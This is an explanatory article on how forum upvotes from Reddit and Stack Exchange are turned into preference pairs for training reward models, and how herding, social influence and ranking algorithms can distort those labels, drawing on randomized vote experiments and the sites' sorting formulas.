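# Herding and Social Influence in Forum Votes Used to Train Reward Models

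## How forum votes become training labels for reward models

Many internet forums let readers vote posts up or down and show the running total beside each post. Examples include Reddit, a discussion site made up of topic forums called subreddits, and Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. AI developers use these votes to train reward models, which score an AI system's answers during training so that further training can push the system toward high-scoring answers.

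Training a reward model on forum votes assumes that the answer with more upvotes is better. But forum readers can often see the current score before they vote, and they see some answers sooner than others. The final score therefore depends partly on the earliest votes and on where the site placed the answer, and a reward model trained on such scores can learn these effects along with the quality of the text.

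### From a thread to a preference pair

On 13 November 2021, a user of askculinary, Reddit's forum for cooking questions, asked for the best way to separate about ten pounds of raspberries into individual seeds. At 16:48:30 UTC, someone commented that raspberry stains start out bright and fade within weeks. Two seconds later, someone else suggested Pectinex, an enzyme that breaks down cellulose. The Pectinex comment reached a score of 340, and the stain comment reached 166.

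The thread is the worked example in the documentation of Stanford's Human Preferences dataset, one of several collections built from forum votes. Reddit starts every comment at 1, so the net scores (upvotes minus downvotes) are 339 and 165. The researchers used the post's title and body as the prompt and the two comments as responses. They compared the comments' scores and also their posting times, because an earlier comment has had longer to collect votes. Here the later comment had the higher score, so they could keep the pair. The result is a preference pair, meaning two responses to one prompt, with one labelled "chosen" (Pectinex) and the other "rejected" (stains).

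Converting votes into labels discards a good deal of information. A thread that ended 3 to 2 would produce the same label as one that ended 340 to 166. The label also omits the vote trajectory, meaning the order and dates of the votes, and the number of people who read each comment.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *WorldPM*, a project of Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, that most Stack Exchange replies have fewer than 10 upvotes. They pair any two replies whose scores differ, counting the asker's acceptance of an answer as one extra upvote. In one training pair, two replies to a question about where a beginner in web development can find freelance work scored 11 and 8. If two people who upvoted the higher-scoring reply had upvoted the other one instead, the label would be reversed.

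### The reward model and its loss

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward. Developers typically build one from a language model. They replace the last layer, which predicts the next piece of text, with a layer that converts the network's internal state at the end of the response into that number. They then train the network on preference pairs until the chosen response in a pair tends to score above the rejected one.

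The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the rewards to the labels. It assumes that the probability of preferring one response is the logistic function of the difference between their rewards. For a prompt $x$ and responses $A$ and $B$:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

The Bradley–Terry loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that this formula assigns to the label in the data. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs.

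Suppose a partly trained reward model gives the Pectinex comment 1.2 and the stain comment 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that Pectinex wins is 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. With the opposite label, the loss would be 1.17. The push on the reward gap equals one minus the predicted probability of the label, so it is 0.31 for the actual label and would be 0.69 for the opposite one. An unexpected label therefore moves the model more than an expected one, whether the voters noticed something subtle or the first few happened to upvote the weaker comment.

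Only the difference between the two rewards matters, so rewards of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same probability and the same loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore recommends treating a reward model as a proxy fitted to comparisons and judging it on pairs held out of training.

A trained reward model has two main uses. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the reward model provides the learning signal that would come from an environment, such as a game, in ordinary reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues use an algorithm that compares each response's score with the average for a group of responses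 to the same prompt and penalizes the language model for moving far from its starting point.

The other use of a reward model is to select responses. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N responses, the reward model scores them, and the system outputs the one with the highest reward. The language model does not change. Wang and colleagues drew 256 responses per prompt in one of their tests. In rejection sampling, a related method, developers filter candidate responses by reward and train the language model further on those that remain.

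Either way, the procedure searches for the highest reward, which makes small errors in the reward harmful. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns that in reinforcement learning, errors that look minor in the reward model can grow when a language model trains against it. In the standard setup, a reward gap of $\Delta$ between two responses multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$ at the optimum, where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. With $\beta = 0.1$, a gap of 0.3 caused only by voting accidents multiplies the odds by about 20.

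### What has to hold for "more upvotes" to mean "better"

The loss is computed the same way wherever the labels come from. A developer who uses forum scores as labels relies on three assumptions about the people who voted.

One assumption is that similar numbers of people saw both answers. A net score doesn't account for exposure, the number of people who saw an item and could have voted on it. Suppose 5,000 readers saw the Pectinex comment and only 1,000 saw the comment about stains. Pectinex would then have earned about 7 net votes per hundred readers and the stain comment more than 16, the reverse of the label. Stanford's data include no view counts for comments, so nobody can run this check on the real thread. Differences in posting time put the assumption at risk from the start, and the site's ranking adds to the risk once it determines which answer readers see first.

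The label also assumes that voters judged independently. If 300 people would each have voted the same way without seeing a score, their votes are 300 pieces of evidence, but if most of them followed the first ten, the evidence is much weaker than the total suggests. Even a single visible vote can influence the votes that follow. Stanford's researchers acknowledge this problem in their documentation. They cite a 2013 experiment by Muchnik and colleagues, which found that a high score makes further positive votes more likely, and they note that their labels may not match what users would produce by voting independently.

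Finally, voters must have judged comments on the quality that the developer wants to train for. The stain comment earned a net score of 165 without explaining how to take a raspberry apart, perhaps because readers found it interesting or funny. The researchers chose subreddits where users value comments for their helpfulness, but they caution that the preferred comment is not necessarily the more factual one. This becomes a problem when a developer uses what forum readers enjoyed as the training target for an assistant that people will rely on for correct answers.

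If any of these assumptions fails, collecting more votes does not fix the problem. More votes reduce random error, but additional readers who see the same ranking and scores are open to the same distortion.

### Herding, social influence and position

Position bias is the extra votes an item gets because it is displayed higher. Suppose Reddit showed the two raspberry comments in random order to each reader, and the stain comment got 30 more upvotes per thousand readers when it came first. Those 30 votes would be position bias. Some of them would be due to exposure, because they came from readers who never reached the second comment.

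Social influence bias is the change in a person's rating caused by seeing other people's ratings. A reader shows this bias if they would have skipped the stain comment but upvote it after seeing that 160 people liked it, or if they downvote it because 160 points seems too many.

Herding is a narrower term that means voting with the visible majority because it is the majority. Someone who sees the Pectinex comment at 40 points and the other at 12, and upvotes the Pectinex comment without reading either, is herding. An upvote from someone who read both and preferred the Pectinex comment would not be herding, though it would count the same in the total.

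Vote totals mix these effects, so researchers have to separate them by changing one thing at a time. *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (2025) fits a statistical model to predict how likely an answer is to receive an upvote at each rank on the page, given the balance of earlier votes. The fall in that probability from the top rank downward reflects position bias. To estimate herding, the researchers hold the rank fixed and compare the predicted probability for an answer whose earlier votes were evenly split with that for the same answer after mostly positive or mostly negative votes. No reader saw these hypothetical pages, so the estimates depend on the model having correctly separated quality from rank and vote history.

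### Blind labels

Developers can avoid visible scores by asking people to compare responses in private. A blind label is a judgment made without seeing what others chose. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes an interface of this kind at the AI company Anthropic, where a user sees two responses from a model and is typically asked to pick the more helpful and honest one. Other interfaces ask how much better one response is, on a scale of five or eight points. Developers commonly reduce those answers to a binary label too, according to Lambert, so a rater's click and the raspberry thread end up in the same format.

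Raters and forum voters judge responses under different conditions. A rater sees both responses together, which equalizes exposure, and sees no running score beside either one. Data buyers also give raters detailed instructions about what counts as better, while forum voters mostly follow their own sense of what deserves an upvote. However, a forum label pools many people's reactions, while a rater's label may record only one person's opinion.

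Blind labels, collected without showing raters other people's verdicts, are free of social influence bias but still reflect the raters' own biases. Raters can favour long answers, certain kinds of formatting, flattery, or responses that merely open well, and Lambert reports that such preferences easily pass into the final model.

With either source, "chosen" means better than the alternative shown, so the rejected response may still be sound. In one of Wang and colleagues' Stack Exchange pairs, a user asks whether every continuous function from the rationals to the rationals extends to a continuous function on the real numbers. The chosen answer, with 16 upvotes, says no and gives a counterexample. The rejected answer, with 6 upvotes, opens with a misleading "yes" but then states a correct condition for an extension to exist. A reward model trained on this pair learns to score the counterexample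 higher, but the label doesn't record that both answers contain good mathematics.

### Why developers want votes anyway

Paid comparisons are expensive. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract for preference data costs roughly $500,000, with deliveries spread over about six weeks, and expects buyers to discard a larger share of the early batches because of quality problems. Forum users have already voted for free. Wang and colleagues assembled about 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange, compared with about 7,000 from HelpSteer2, a dataset carefully labelled by trained annotators.

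Forum votes can supplement blind labels instead of replacing them. Askell and colleagues worried that small datasets would limit preference models (their name for reward models), so they added a stage of training on data from Stack Exchange, Reddit and reverted Wikipedia vandalism before fine-tuning on smaller sets of specific human preferences. The extra stage let the models learn more from each later example. Wang and colleagues also used their vote-trained model mainly as a starting point for fine-tuning on other preference data.

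Forum voters are also real users reading about subjects they care about, and there are far more of them than any company could hire. Stanford's researchers point out that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and from developed, Western, English-speaking countries, so they don't represent people in general. Wang and colleagues still see a broad crowd as an advantage over a few annotators, and they argue that researchers should treat apparent contradictions in forum data as real differences in preference instead of filtering them out as noise. That is a reasonable way to interpret disagreement between voters. But herding makes votes agree because voters can see one another's choices, and a final score doesn't show whether voters agreed independently or followed one another.

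## Experiments that randomly gave posts an early vote

### Why past votes cannot separate quality from influence

Even a comment's full vote history would not show whether readers followed one another, because herding and quality can both produce the same record. Suppose comments that collect five upvotes in their first ten minutes go on to earn far more votes than comments that collect none. Later readers may have copied the earlier ones, or the comments may have been good and pleased both groups.

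Asking voters is not much help in measuring social influence. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, cite a survey in which Reddit users said that social influence had little effect on their votes, which is hard to reconcile with the results of the two researchers' own experiments on the site.

Statistical adjustment comes closer to isolating the effect of early votes, but it needs a further assumption. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram, 2019) studied three Stack Exchange sites: English, Math and Super User, which covers computer hardware and software. In an ordinary regression of an answer's later votes on its earliest ones, the early votes looked 1.8 to 2.3 times as influential as they did under instrumental variables, a method that uses only the variation in early votes that comes from an outside cause,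 in this case how soon the answer arrived. One would expect this gap if good answers attract votes both early and late. But the method works only if speed affects later votes solely through the early votes and the answer's place on the page. Fast answers may also be shorter or less careful than slow ones, which could affect later votes directly.

A random first vote removes the need for that assumption. Researchers take new comments, let a lottery pick some of them, add one upvote to each and leave the rest alone. The lottery ignores the text, so the groups contain equally good comments on average. If $S$ is the final net score without the researchers' own vote, the effect of the vote is

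$$E[S \mid \text{upvoted}] - E[S \mid \text{left alone}]$$

Without subtracting the vote that the experimenters added, the upvoted group would finish one point ahead even if nobody had reacted to it. The result is an average over many comments. It can't show how any particular comment would have done without its first vote, because that comment was only observed with it.

### The 2013 experiment

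*Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) reports the best-known of these experiments, run on a social news site where users submit links, comment on them and vote on the comments. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*, between December 2010 and May 2011 the researchers gave 4,049 new comments an upvote and 1,942 a downvote, and left 95,290 alone. They gave about two upvotes for every downvote because the site's users voted in roughly that ratio.

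The site listed comments by recency, not score, as Glenski and Weninger point out. A false vote therefore changed the score that readers saw without moving the comment up or down the page. This separates social influence from position bias, which few other experiments on live sites do.

The false upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to rate the comment positively. By the end, the upvoted comments had an average rating 25% higher than the comments left alone, and MIT News reports that they were 30% more likely to reach a very high rating.

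The next viewer can account for only a small part of the 25% rise in final ratings. If 5 in 100 viewers ordinarily upvote a comment, a 32% increase makes that 6.6 in 100, so the next viewer adds only 0.016 extra upvotes on average. Most of the rise must have come from the many viewers after that, some of whom saw a score that earlier viewers had already pushed up. Muchnik and colleagues call this accumulating herding.

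The effect was small when measured in votes. The comments in the experiment received about three ratings each (308,515 in total), so their average net score cannot have been much above three, and a quarter of that is less than one vote.

False downvotes did not lower final ratings. Taylor explains in his summary of the study, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, that some readers followed the downvote and others corrected it with an upvote, so the two reactions cancelled out. Aral told MIT News that people are "more skeptical of negative social influence".

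The effect of upvotes also varied by topic. Comments on politics, on culture and society, and on business showed positive herding, while those on economics, IT, fun and general news did not. Matthew Jackson, a Stanford economist who was not involved in the study, asked whether herding depends on how subjective or emotional an issue is. The lack of a detectable effect in IT would be good news for anyone training on programming forums, but the evidence is weak. The 4,049 upvoted comments average fewer than 600 for each of the seven topics, and a sample that small could easily miss a real effect.

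Muchnik and colleagues also found that herding differed depending on whether people were viewing the opinions of friends or enemies. Duncan Watts, a social influence researcher then at Microsoft, took the results to mean that it was friends who corrected unfair downvotes.

### Changed opinions and greater turnout

An early vote can raise a score by changing readers' opinions or by getting more of them to vote. To see the difference, let $N$ be a comment's exposure, $t$ the share of those readers who vote (the turnout) and $p$ the share of votes that are upvotes. The net score is

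$$S = N\,t\,(2p - 1)$$

Suppose 1,000 people read a comment, 5% of them vote, and 80% of the votes are positive. The comment gets 40 upvotes and 10 downvotes, a net score of 30. If turnout rises to 6% and opinions stay the same, it gets 48 upvotes and 12 downvotes, a net score of 36. If turnout stays at 5% but 86% of the votes are positive, it gets 43 upvotes and 7 downvotes, the same net score of 36.

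Muchnik and colleagues observed the same users many times and knew whether each one upvoted, downvoted or abstained, so they could separate changes in opinion from changes in who voted. According to Taylor, false upvotes and false downvotes both drew attention to a comment and brought in more voters. The researchers found little sign that the false votes attracted a different type of voter, such as people who like everything. But the proportion of upvotes changed within groups of similar users. Taylor concludes that changed opinion is at least one significant component of the effect, though this doesn't establish how much of the 25% it explains.

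Higher turnout also helps explain why false downvotes did so little damage. Most votes on the site were positive, so additional voters tended to raise a comment's net score even when a false downvote had drawn their attention. In the example above, suppose a false downvote lowers approval from 80% to 77% but raises turnout from 5% to 5.6%. The comment then gets about 43 upvotes and 13 downvotes, and its net score is again 30. After a false upvote, the additional turnout and the change in opinion both raise the score.

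*Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (Glenski, Johnston and Weninger, 2015) estimated that only about 0.25% of Reddit's daily visitors vote on what they view. If that is roughly right, anything that persuades one more visitor in a thousand to vote increases the number of votes by about 40%.

Visible disagreement seems to increase engagement. In *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, Donati and Song (2026) randomly varied the comments beneath a racial justice organization's Facebook posts, which reached around one million users in the United States. Opposing comments increased reactions, comments and link clicks by 15–43% compared with no comments, while supportive comments had little effect. In a separate survey experiment, similar opposing comments made people's attitudes less progressive and reduced their donations to the organization. These percentages don't transfer to forum scores,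 because a written comment carries an argument, unlike a vote. Still, the pattern resembles the response to false downvotes in 2013, when some people opposed the downvotes and others went along with them.

The distinction matters to anyone who turns scores into labels. If an early vote only raises turnout, the additional votes still reflect voters' own opinions, and the proportion of upvotes stays accurate. Comparing two comments by their totals is misleading, though, because a larger share of one comment's readers voted. If the early vote changes opinions, the proportion is wrong as well. Separate counts of upvotes and downvotes would at least show the proportion, but Reddit removed those counts from its pages in July 2014.

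### Random votes on Reddit

Glenski and Weninger ran two experiments on Reddit, one on posts and one on comments, from September 2013 to January 2014. Every two minutes, a program found the newest post on the site and gave it an upvote, a downvote or nothing, with equal probability. A separate program did the same for the newest comment on the top post in Reddit's "rising" list. The programs cast their votes immediately or after a random delay of up to an hour. Four days later, the programs recorded the final scores, and the researchers subtracted their own votes.

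A single upvote raised the average final score of a post by 11.02%. In *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit*, Collins reports that upvoted posts averaged a bit over 32 points. The posts left alone must have averaged about 29, so one vote from the researchers led to about three more. But the typical post gained nothing, since Glenski and colleagues found a median score of 2 with or without the upvote.

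The increase in the average therefore came from a minority of posts that did very well. An upvoted post was 7.9% more likely than an untouched one to reach a score of 1,000, and 24.6% more likely to reach 2,000. Few posts get that far, so these estimates are less certain than the average. The average is also hard to work with because a few enormous scores dominate it. The difference in averages became statistically significant when the researchers dropped the top 1% of posts. Rank-based tests, which ignore how large the largest scores are, also detected a difference in the full sample.

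An early downvote lowered posts' average final score by 5.15% and their median final score from 2 to 1. It did not reduce their chance of reaching a very high score.

Comments responded differently. An upvote did not significantly raise their average score, although the rank-based tests did find a shift. A downvote cut their average score by 37.4% and their chance of reaching a score of 2,000 by 46.6%.

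The researchers had expected immediate votes to matter most. On posts, a delay of up to an hour made little difference to the average. On comments, the effect of an upvote faded as the delay grew, and with an hour's delay it was no longer significant at the 99% confidence level in rank-based tests. Posts and comments may differ because half of all posts finish with a score of 2 or below, so a vote that arrives an hour late may still be one of the first. Readers of a busy comment thread may have moved on by then.

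The results also varied by subreddit. Among the 500 subreddits with the most posts, 22% showed a significant effect of upvotes, 21.6% showed a significant effect of downvotes, and 5.4% showed both. If the two effects occurred independently, about 4.8% of subreddits would show both, so these figures give little reason to think that some communities are especially prone to follow both upvotes and downvotes. The experiment could have missed effects in the other subreddits, because its 93,019 posts average fewer than 190 per subreddit, divided among three groups, and scores vary so much that only a large effect would be detectable.

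### Why downvotes faded on one site and lasted on the other

On the site in the 2013 study, false downvotes had no lasting effect on average, but on Reddit they lowered the final scores of both posts and comments.

| | Muchnik and colleagues: comments | Glenski and Weninger: Reddit posts | Glenski and Weninger: Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given an upvote | 4,049 | 30,998 | 35,704 |
| Given a downvote | 1,942 | 30,796 | 31,830 |
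| Left alone | 95,290 | 31,225 | 28,952 |
| Order on the page | By recency | Higher scores first, with a bonus for timely votes | By proportion of upvotes, among replies to the same parent |
| Average score after an upvote | +25% | +11.02% | No significant change |
| Average score after a downvote | No significant change | −5.15% | −37.4% |

The most likely explanation is that fewer readers see a downvoted item on Reddit, because the ranking moves it down the page. On the 2013 site, a downvoted comment kept its place, so readers still saw it and could correct the vote. Reddit shows only 200 comments in a thread by default, and Glenski and Weninger suggest that in a large thread a single downvote may be enough to push a comment out of view.

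They also attribute most of the gain from upvotes on posts to greater visibility. If so, much of the effect they measured on posts is position bias, although they call it herding: the upvote moved the post up, more people saw it, and most of those who voted upvoted it. They could not test this explanation for comments because they did not record each comment's position in its thread.

Friendship may also have contributed. If Watts read the results correctly, friends helped to correct downvotes on the 2013 site. Reddit has hardly any friendships between users. Glenski and Weninger looked for pairs of users who often replied to each other and found that more than 99.9% of comments answered someone the commenter had never replied to before.

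A general habit of upvoting cannot explain the difference, because downvotes did lasting harm on Reddit, where most votes are also upvotes and the rules discourage downvoting anything on topic. Watts wondered whether the asymmetry in the 2013 results came from a positive bias peculiar to the site studied.

Part of the disagreement could be due to chance. Only 1,942 comments were given a downvote in the 2013 study. If the standard deviation of scores on that site was twice the mean, random variation would typically move the average of a group that size by about 4.5%. A fall of 5%, like the one on Reddit posts, would therefore have been hard to detect. Random variation of that size would not hide a fall of 37%, like the one on Reddit comments, so the contrast with those comments needs another explanation.

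The Reddit comment experiment has a weakness of its own, however. With equal probabilities, each of its three groups should contain about 32,160 comments, give or take a few hundred. The upvoted group has about 3,500 too many and the untouched group about 3,200 too few, which is far beyond what chance would produce. Perhaps some comments dropped out after the lottery, or the program did not assign them as intended. In either case the groups may have differed in more than the researchers' votes, and the 37.4% deserves less confidence than the results for posts, whose groups are as even as they should be. (The paper's introduction gives the number of comments as 128,316. That is exactly the 96,486 in the table with the downvoted group counted twice.)

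### Hidden scores and later experiments

Another way to measure social influence is to hide the score from some readers. The best-known example outside forums is a set of experiments on an artificial music market, in which some listeners could see how often others had downloaded each song. Glenski and Weninger describe a forum-like study by Wu and Huberman, who compared a platform that showed earlier ratings before people voted with one that showed them only afterwards. Opinions followed regular patterns when people could not see earlier ratings, but ended up either neutral or in a polarized consensus when they could. However, Wu and Huberman did not randomly assign users to the platforms, and two platforms differ in their users and subjects as well as in what they display.

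Reddit lets moderators hide the scores of new comments in their subreddit for up to a day, a setting that would suit a randomized trial. Because moderators choose whether to use it, subreddits that hide scores may already differ from those that don't. Hiding the scores also leaves the ranking in place, so readers can still infer a good deal about the scores from which comment comes first.

Researchers have more control when they recruit participants and build the page themselves. Hogg and Lerman set up a small market of science stories and randomly varied how it presented them. They found that the unpredictability of outcomes depends partly on how the site presents the stories, so it is not an inherent property of social influence. Dev and colleagues, in their review of such work, cite a simulation by Hogg and a co-author with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where social signals affected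 an item's popularity about half as much as its position or its content did. Paid workers don't vote for the same reasons as forum users, which limits what such simulations can show about Reddit.

*Good Question!* (2026) describes a more recent trial on Stack Overflow, Stack Exchange's programming site, which AI developers draw on heavily. The trial ran from June to October 2022 and was designed to give one upvote to 4,800 new questions and two upvotes to another 4,800, with 24,000 questions as controls. The first vote arrived within six hours of posting, and the second followed two hours later to match the usual pace of feedback. The trial tested whether positive feedback makes people contribute more, so it concerns the effect of votes on the person who asked. Its votes also went to questions, while preference pairs from Stack Exchange compare answers.

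Several months after the trial, the researchers deleted the accounts they had used, which removed every experimental vote. They describe this as leaving no long-run distortion, which holds for their own votes, but any votes that other users cast differently because of the experimental ones would have remained.

Language models cannot yet replace human voters in these experiments. *Bias Cascade* (2026) reports an attempt to reproduce the effect with twelve simulated readers, who voted in turn on a comment about extending library hours during exams. The comment started at 0, +1 or −1, and each reader saw the current score. All twelve upvoted it every time, so the final scores were 12, 13 and 11. The model had learned that an early upvote should attract more upvotes, but the starting score did not change how its simulated readers voted. A developer who tested a voting system on simulated users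 like these would find no social influence.

### How far the results carry over to training data

The cleanest evidence comes from a single site that the researchers cannot name. Smithsonian Magazine reports that the site's administrators worried about users' privacy, and MIT News mentions legal reasons. Outsiders therefore can't check how its pages looked or repeat the experiment there. The Reddit experiments date from 2013 and 2014, and Reddit had changed how it displays votes by 2021, when the raspberry thread in Stanford's dataset was posted.

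When scores are low, it is hard to tell from a percentage increase whether a label would change. The two Stack Exchange replies about freelance work scored 11 and 8. If an early upvote had raised the lower score by 25%, that reply would have reached 10 and still lost. The stain comment in the raspberry thread would have needed more than double its score to win. An average effect reverses a label only when the two scores are already close. But the effect varied widely between posts, and on Reddit a minority of them gained a great deal.

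In threads with few votes, a stray vote may distort scores more than the votes it attracts. The Reddit researchers subtracted their own votes before comparing scores, but a dataset keeps every accidental, careless or friendly vote, along with any votes it attracted. On the 2013 site, one false upvote attracted less than one additional net vote on average, so the false vote itself made up more than half of the total distortion. Most comments in the Reddit experiment never received a vote from anyone else, and a single vote is enough to decide which of two such comments scores higher.

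Question-and-answer forums are the largest gap in the evidence. Their voters often know the subject and can check many answers by running the code or following the proof, which might make them less likely to follow a visible score. The weak results for IT and economics in 2013 fit that idea, but the estimates from Stack Exchange fit it less well. Dev and colleagues found that early votes increased later ones on all three sites, even after correcting for quality. When they defined early votes as the first 5% of the votes on a question's answers, the coefficient was 0.44 for English and 0.36 for Math, a difference within the margins of error. It was 0.80 for Super User, arguably the most technical of the three.

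The coefficients shrank as the researchers counted more of the votes as early, falling to between 0.29 and 0.53 when they used the first 30%. They conclude that the first few votes skew later votes the most. This is the best available evidence on expert voters, but it assumes that quick answers are no better or worse than slow ones in ways that later voters notice. A trial that gave early votes to answers at random and then tracked other users' votes would not need this assumption.

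## How an early lead grows through ranking and visible scores

One early vote can attract several more because forums sort answers by score and display the score beside each answer. The sorting affects how many readers see an answer, and the displayed score can influence how they vote. Their votes change the score, which can then affect the ranking and later voters.

### From the first vote to a lasting lead

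Suppose two people post equally good answers, A and B, within a minute of each other, and the first reader happens to upvote A. The site now lists A above B. Some readers stop after the first answer, so A gets more readers than B. A's readers also see that someone has already upvoted it, and a few upvote it when they would otherwise have downvoted it or moved on. By evening A has 5 points and B has 2, so the next readers see A on top with a bigger lead than the morning's readers saw.

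Ranking and visible scores can each keep an early lead growing without the other. The site in the 2013 experiment listed comments by recency, so a false upvote could influence later voters only through the visible score. If a forum hid its scores but still sorted by them, an early vote could influence later voters only by changing the comment's position. Most forums both sort by votes and show them, so the two effects are hard to separate in ordinary voting data.

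Good posts can go unnoticed because of bad luck early on. Dev and colleagues cite a study by Gilbert, who found that Reddit's users overlooked 52% of the most popular links the first time someone submitted them. Since these links later did very well, their content can't have held them back the first time, although the title or the time of day may have.

Sites could weaken the feedback between ranking and votes by showing posts in random order. Glenski and Weninger describe an experiment in which Lerman and Hogg had people rate posts in several orders. Random order gave the least biased ratings but showed readers a lot of uninteresting material. Ordering by earlier positive votes gave highly inconsistent results, because small early differences carried through to the final ratings.

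Readers sometimes vote against the ranking. In a study of Amazon reviews by Sipos and co-authors, reviews received more votes when they were ranked too high or too low, and the votes were more one-sided the further a review was from its correct position. If readers upvote underrated reviews and downvote overrated ones, some misplaced reviews will move toward their correct position, but readers can only correct the ones they see.

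### Reddit's "hot" and "best" orders

Reddit's "hot" order ranks posts by net score and posting time:

$$\text{hot} = y\,\log_{10} z + \frac{t}{45000}$$

Here $z$ is the absolute value of the net score (or 1 if the net score is 0), and $y$ is 1, 0 or −1 depending on whether the net score is positive, zero or negative. The posting time $t$ is in seconds since a date in December 2005. Since 45,000 seconds is 12.5 hours, a post needs ten times the net score of one posted 12.5 hours later to rank level with it.

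The logarithm makes early votes count for more, and this is its purpose according to a comment in code that Blender, a 3D graphics project, adapted from Reddit. Going from 1 point to 2 raises a post's "hot" value as much as being posted 3 hours and 46 minutes later. Going from 10 to 11 equals 31 minutes, and going from 100 to 101 equals about 3 minutes. A downvote that takes a new post from 1 point to 0 leaves its "hot" value unchanged, but the next upvote only brings the post back to 1 point, so it doesn't raise the value either.

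In *Deriving the Reddit Formula*, Miller started from a reader's expected enjoyment of a post and arrived at a formula similar to Reddit's, but with an extra term that divides the net score by roughly the total number of votes. Without that term, a post can rank higher just because more people saw it. Suppose one post has 40 upvotes and 10 downvotes, and another of the same age has 400 and 100. On each, 80% of the votes are upvotes, and Miller's formula gives them nearly equal values before the allowance for age (0.58 and 0.60). Reddit's formula gives the second post an advantage equal to being 12.5 hours newer.

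The time term gives newer posts a higher starting value, so they eventually overtake older ones. "Hot" therefore limits how long an early lead lasts, but it also makes a lead easier to gain in the first hours. When a preference pair is made from two comments on one post, "hot" affects how many people open the thread, and the order of the comments affects which one they read first.

For comments, Reddit introduced an order called "best" in October 2009. The older "top" order put the highest scores first, which favoured early comments, according to *new best comment sorting system*, an announcement by the discussion forum LessWrong when it adopted Reddit's change. "Best" looks at the share of votes that are upvotes and makes a cautious allowance for small numbers. It ranks comments by the Wilson lower bound, the lower end of a confidence interval for the share of upvotes a comment would get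 from a very large number of voters. For $n$ votes with a share $\hat p$ of upvotes, the bound is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} - z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

In this formula, $z$ sets the confidence level. A version of the code published by the GitHub user symisc sets $z$ to about 1.28, for 80% confidence. A comment with 10 upvotes and 1 downvote then gets 0.74 and ranks above one with 40 upvotes and 20 downvotes, which gets 0.59. Their net scores are 9 and 20, so a dataset built on net scores would still label the second comment "chosen".

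"Best" dampens an early lead once comments have enough votes, because a large total doesn't help a comment that many voters disliked. It dampens the lead less when comments have few votes. A new comment, which has only its author's automatic upvote, starts with a score of 0.38. One more upvote raises that to 0.55, while a downvote lowers it to 0.16. After 25 votes, another upvote typically adds about 0.01.

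*A decade later, Reddit's comment sorting still fails to do its job* (2019) estimates that the score of a comment with 85% upvotes takes about 25 votes to settle. With $z$ at 1.28 it takes longer, since the bound is 0.74 after 25 votes and only 0.80 after 100. A late comment has to collect those votes from low on the page, where few people see it. The developers of Lemmy, an open-source alternative to Reddit, rejected Wilson ranking because it ignores time, which they say leaves early comments on top and new ones unseen, especially in small communities.

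Both Reddit formulas come from code that the company once published, and outsiders can't confirm that the live site still uses them. Reddit has also used other variants. Notes by mitodl, an MIT project that reused Reddit's code, describe an adjusted "hot" order for the front page that stops busy communities from crowding out quiet ones.

### Stack Exchange's score and trending orders

Stack Exchange ranks answers by net score. In *alternate sorting orders* (2009), Stack Overflow's developers hesitated to adopt Reddit's "best" order because questions rarely had more than 30 answers and readers might be confused to see a low score above a high one. They also expected fewer downvotes than on Reddit, because a Stack Overflow user loses some reputation by downvoting.

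A shortage of downvotes would have made "best" less useful there anyway. If nobody downvotes, the Wilson bound reduces to $n/(n + z^2)$, which rises with every vote, so "best" sorts answers by vote total.

When Stack Exchange redesigned its sorting menu in 2022, it kept "highest score" as the default. The accepted answer used to be an exception, because the site pinned the asker's choice to the top whatever its score. Stack Overflow stopped pinning accepted answers after a test, but some other sites in the network still do it, according to the tag page *Questions tagged [answer-order]*.

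Pinning also affects older training data. While the site pinned accepted answers, an accepted answer stayed above the others, perhaps for years, and its score includes any votes it gained there. Alibaba's WorldPM project counts acceptance as one extra upvote in addition to those votes.

Most votes come long after the ranking has formed. Stack Overflow found that only about a fifth of upvotes on positively scored answers arrive on the first day, and most arrive after the answer is two years old. In March 2022 its staff wrote that some established answers had so many votes that a newer, better answer would probably never become visible.

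Their solution was a new order called Trending, which Stack Overflow (2022) introduced that June. It halves the value of every vote each year:

$$T = \sum_i v_i \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{a_i/365}$$

where $v_i$ is 1 for an upvote and −1 for a downvote, and $a_i$ is the age of the vote in days. An answer that gains a steady 10 net votes a year for 14 years has a score of 140 but a Trending score of only about 14. A newer answer that gained 30 net votes over its first year has a Trending score of about 22 and moves ahead.

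Trending reduces the advantage of old votes, but at launch it was optional and applied only on Stack Overflow. It also left questions less than three months old in score order, so it did not counter the influence of the first votes. In a trial calculation on past votes, halving the weight of votes each year changed 7.5% of top answers. The others may have stayed on top because they deserved to, or because their position kept attracting recent votes. The page still showed the ordinary scores, so readers could follow the old majority even when the order had changed.

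### An equation for one vote

*Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, by Chang Liu, Yixin Wang and Moontae Lee, puts position and earlier votes into one equation. Among people who vote on an answer, the probability of an upvote is

$$P(\text{upvote}) = \sigma\!\left(q + \lambda R + \nu L + \frac{\beta}{1 + D}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

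The function $\sigma$ is the same logistic function that the Bradley–Terry model uses. The other symbols have these meanings:

- $q$ is the answer's quality.
- $R$ is the share of its earlier votes that were positive, and $\lambda$ is how strongly voters respond to that share.
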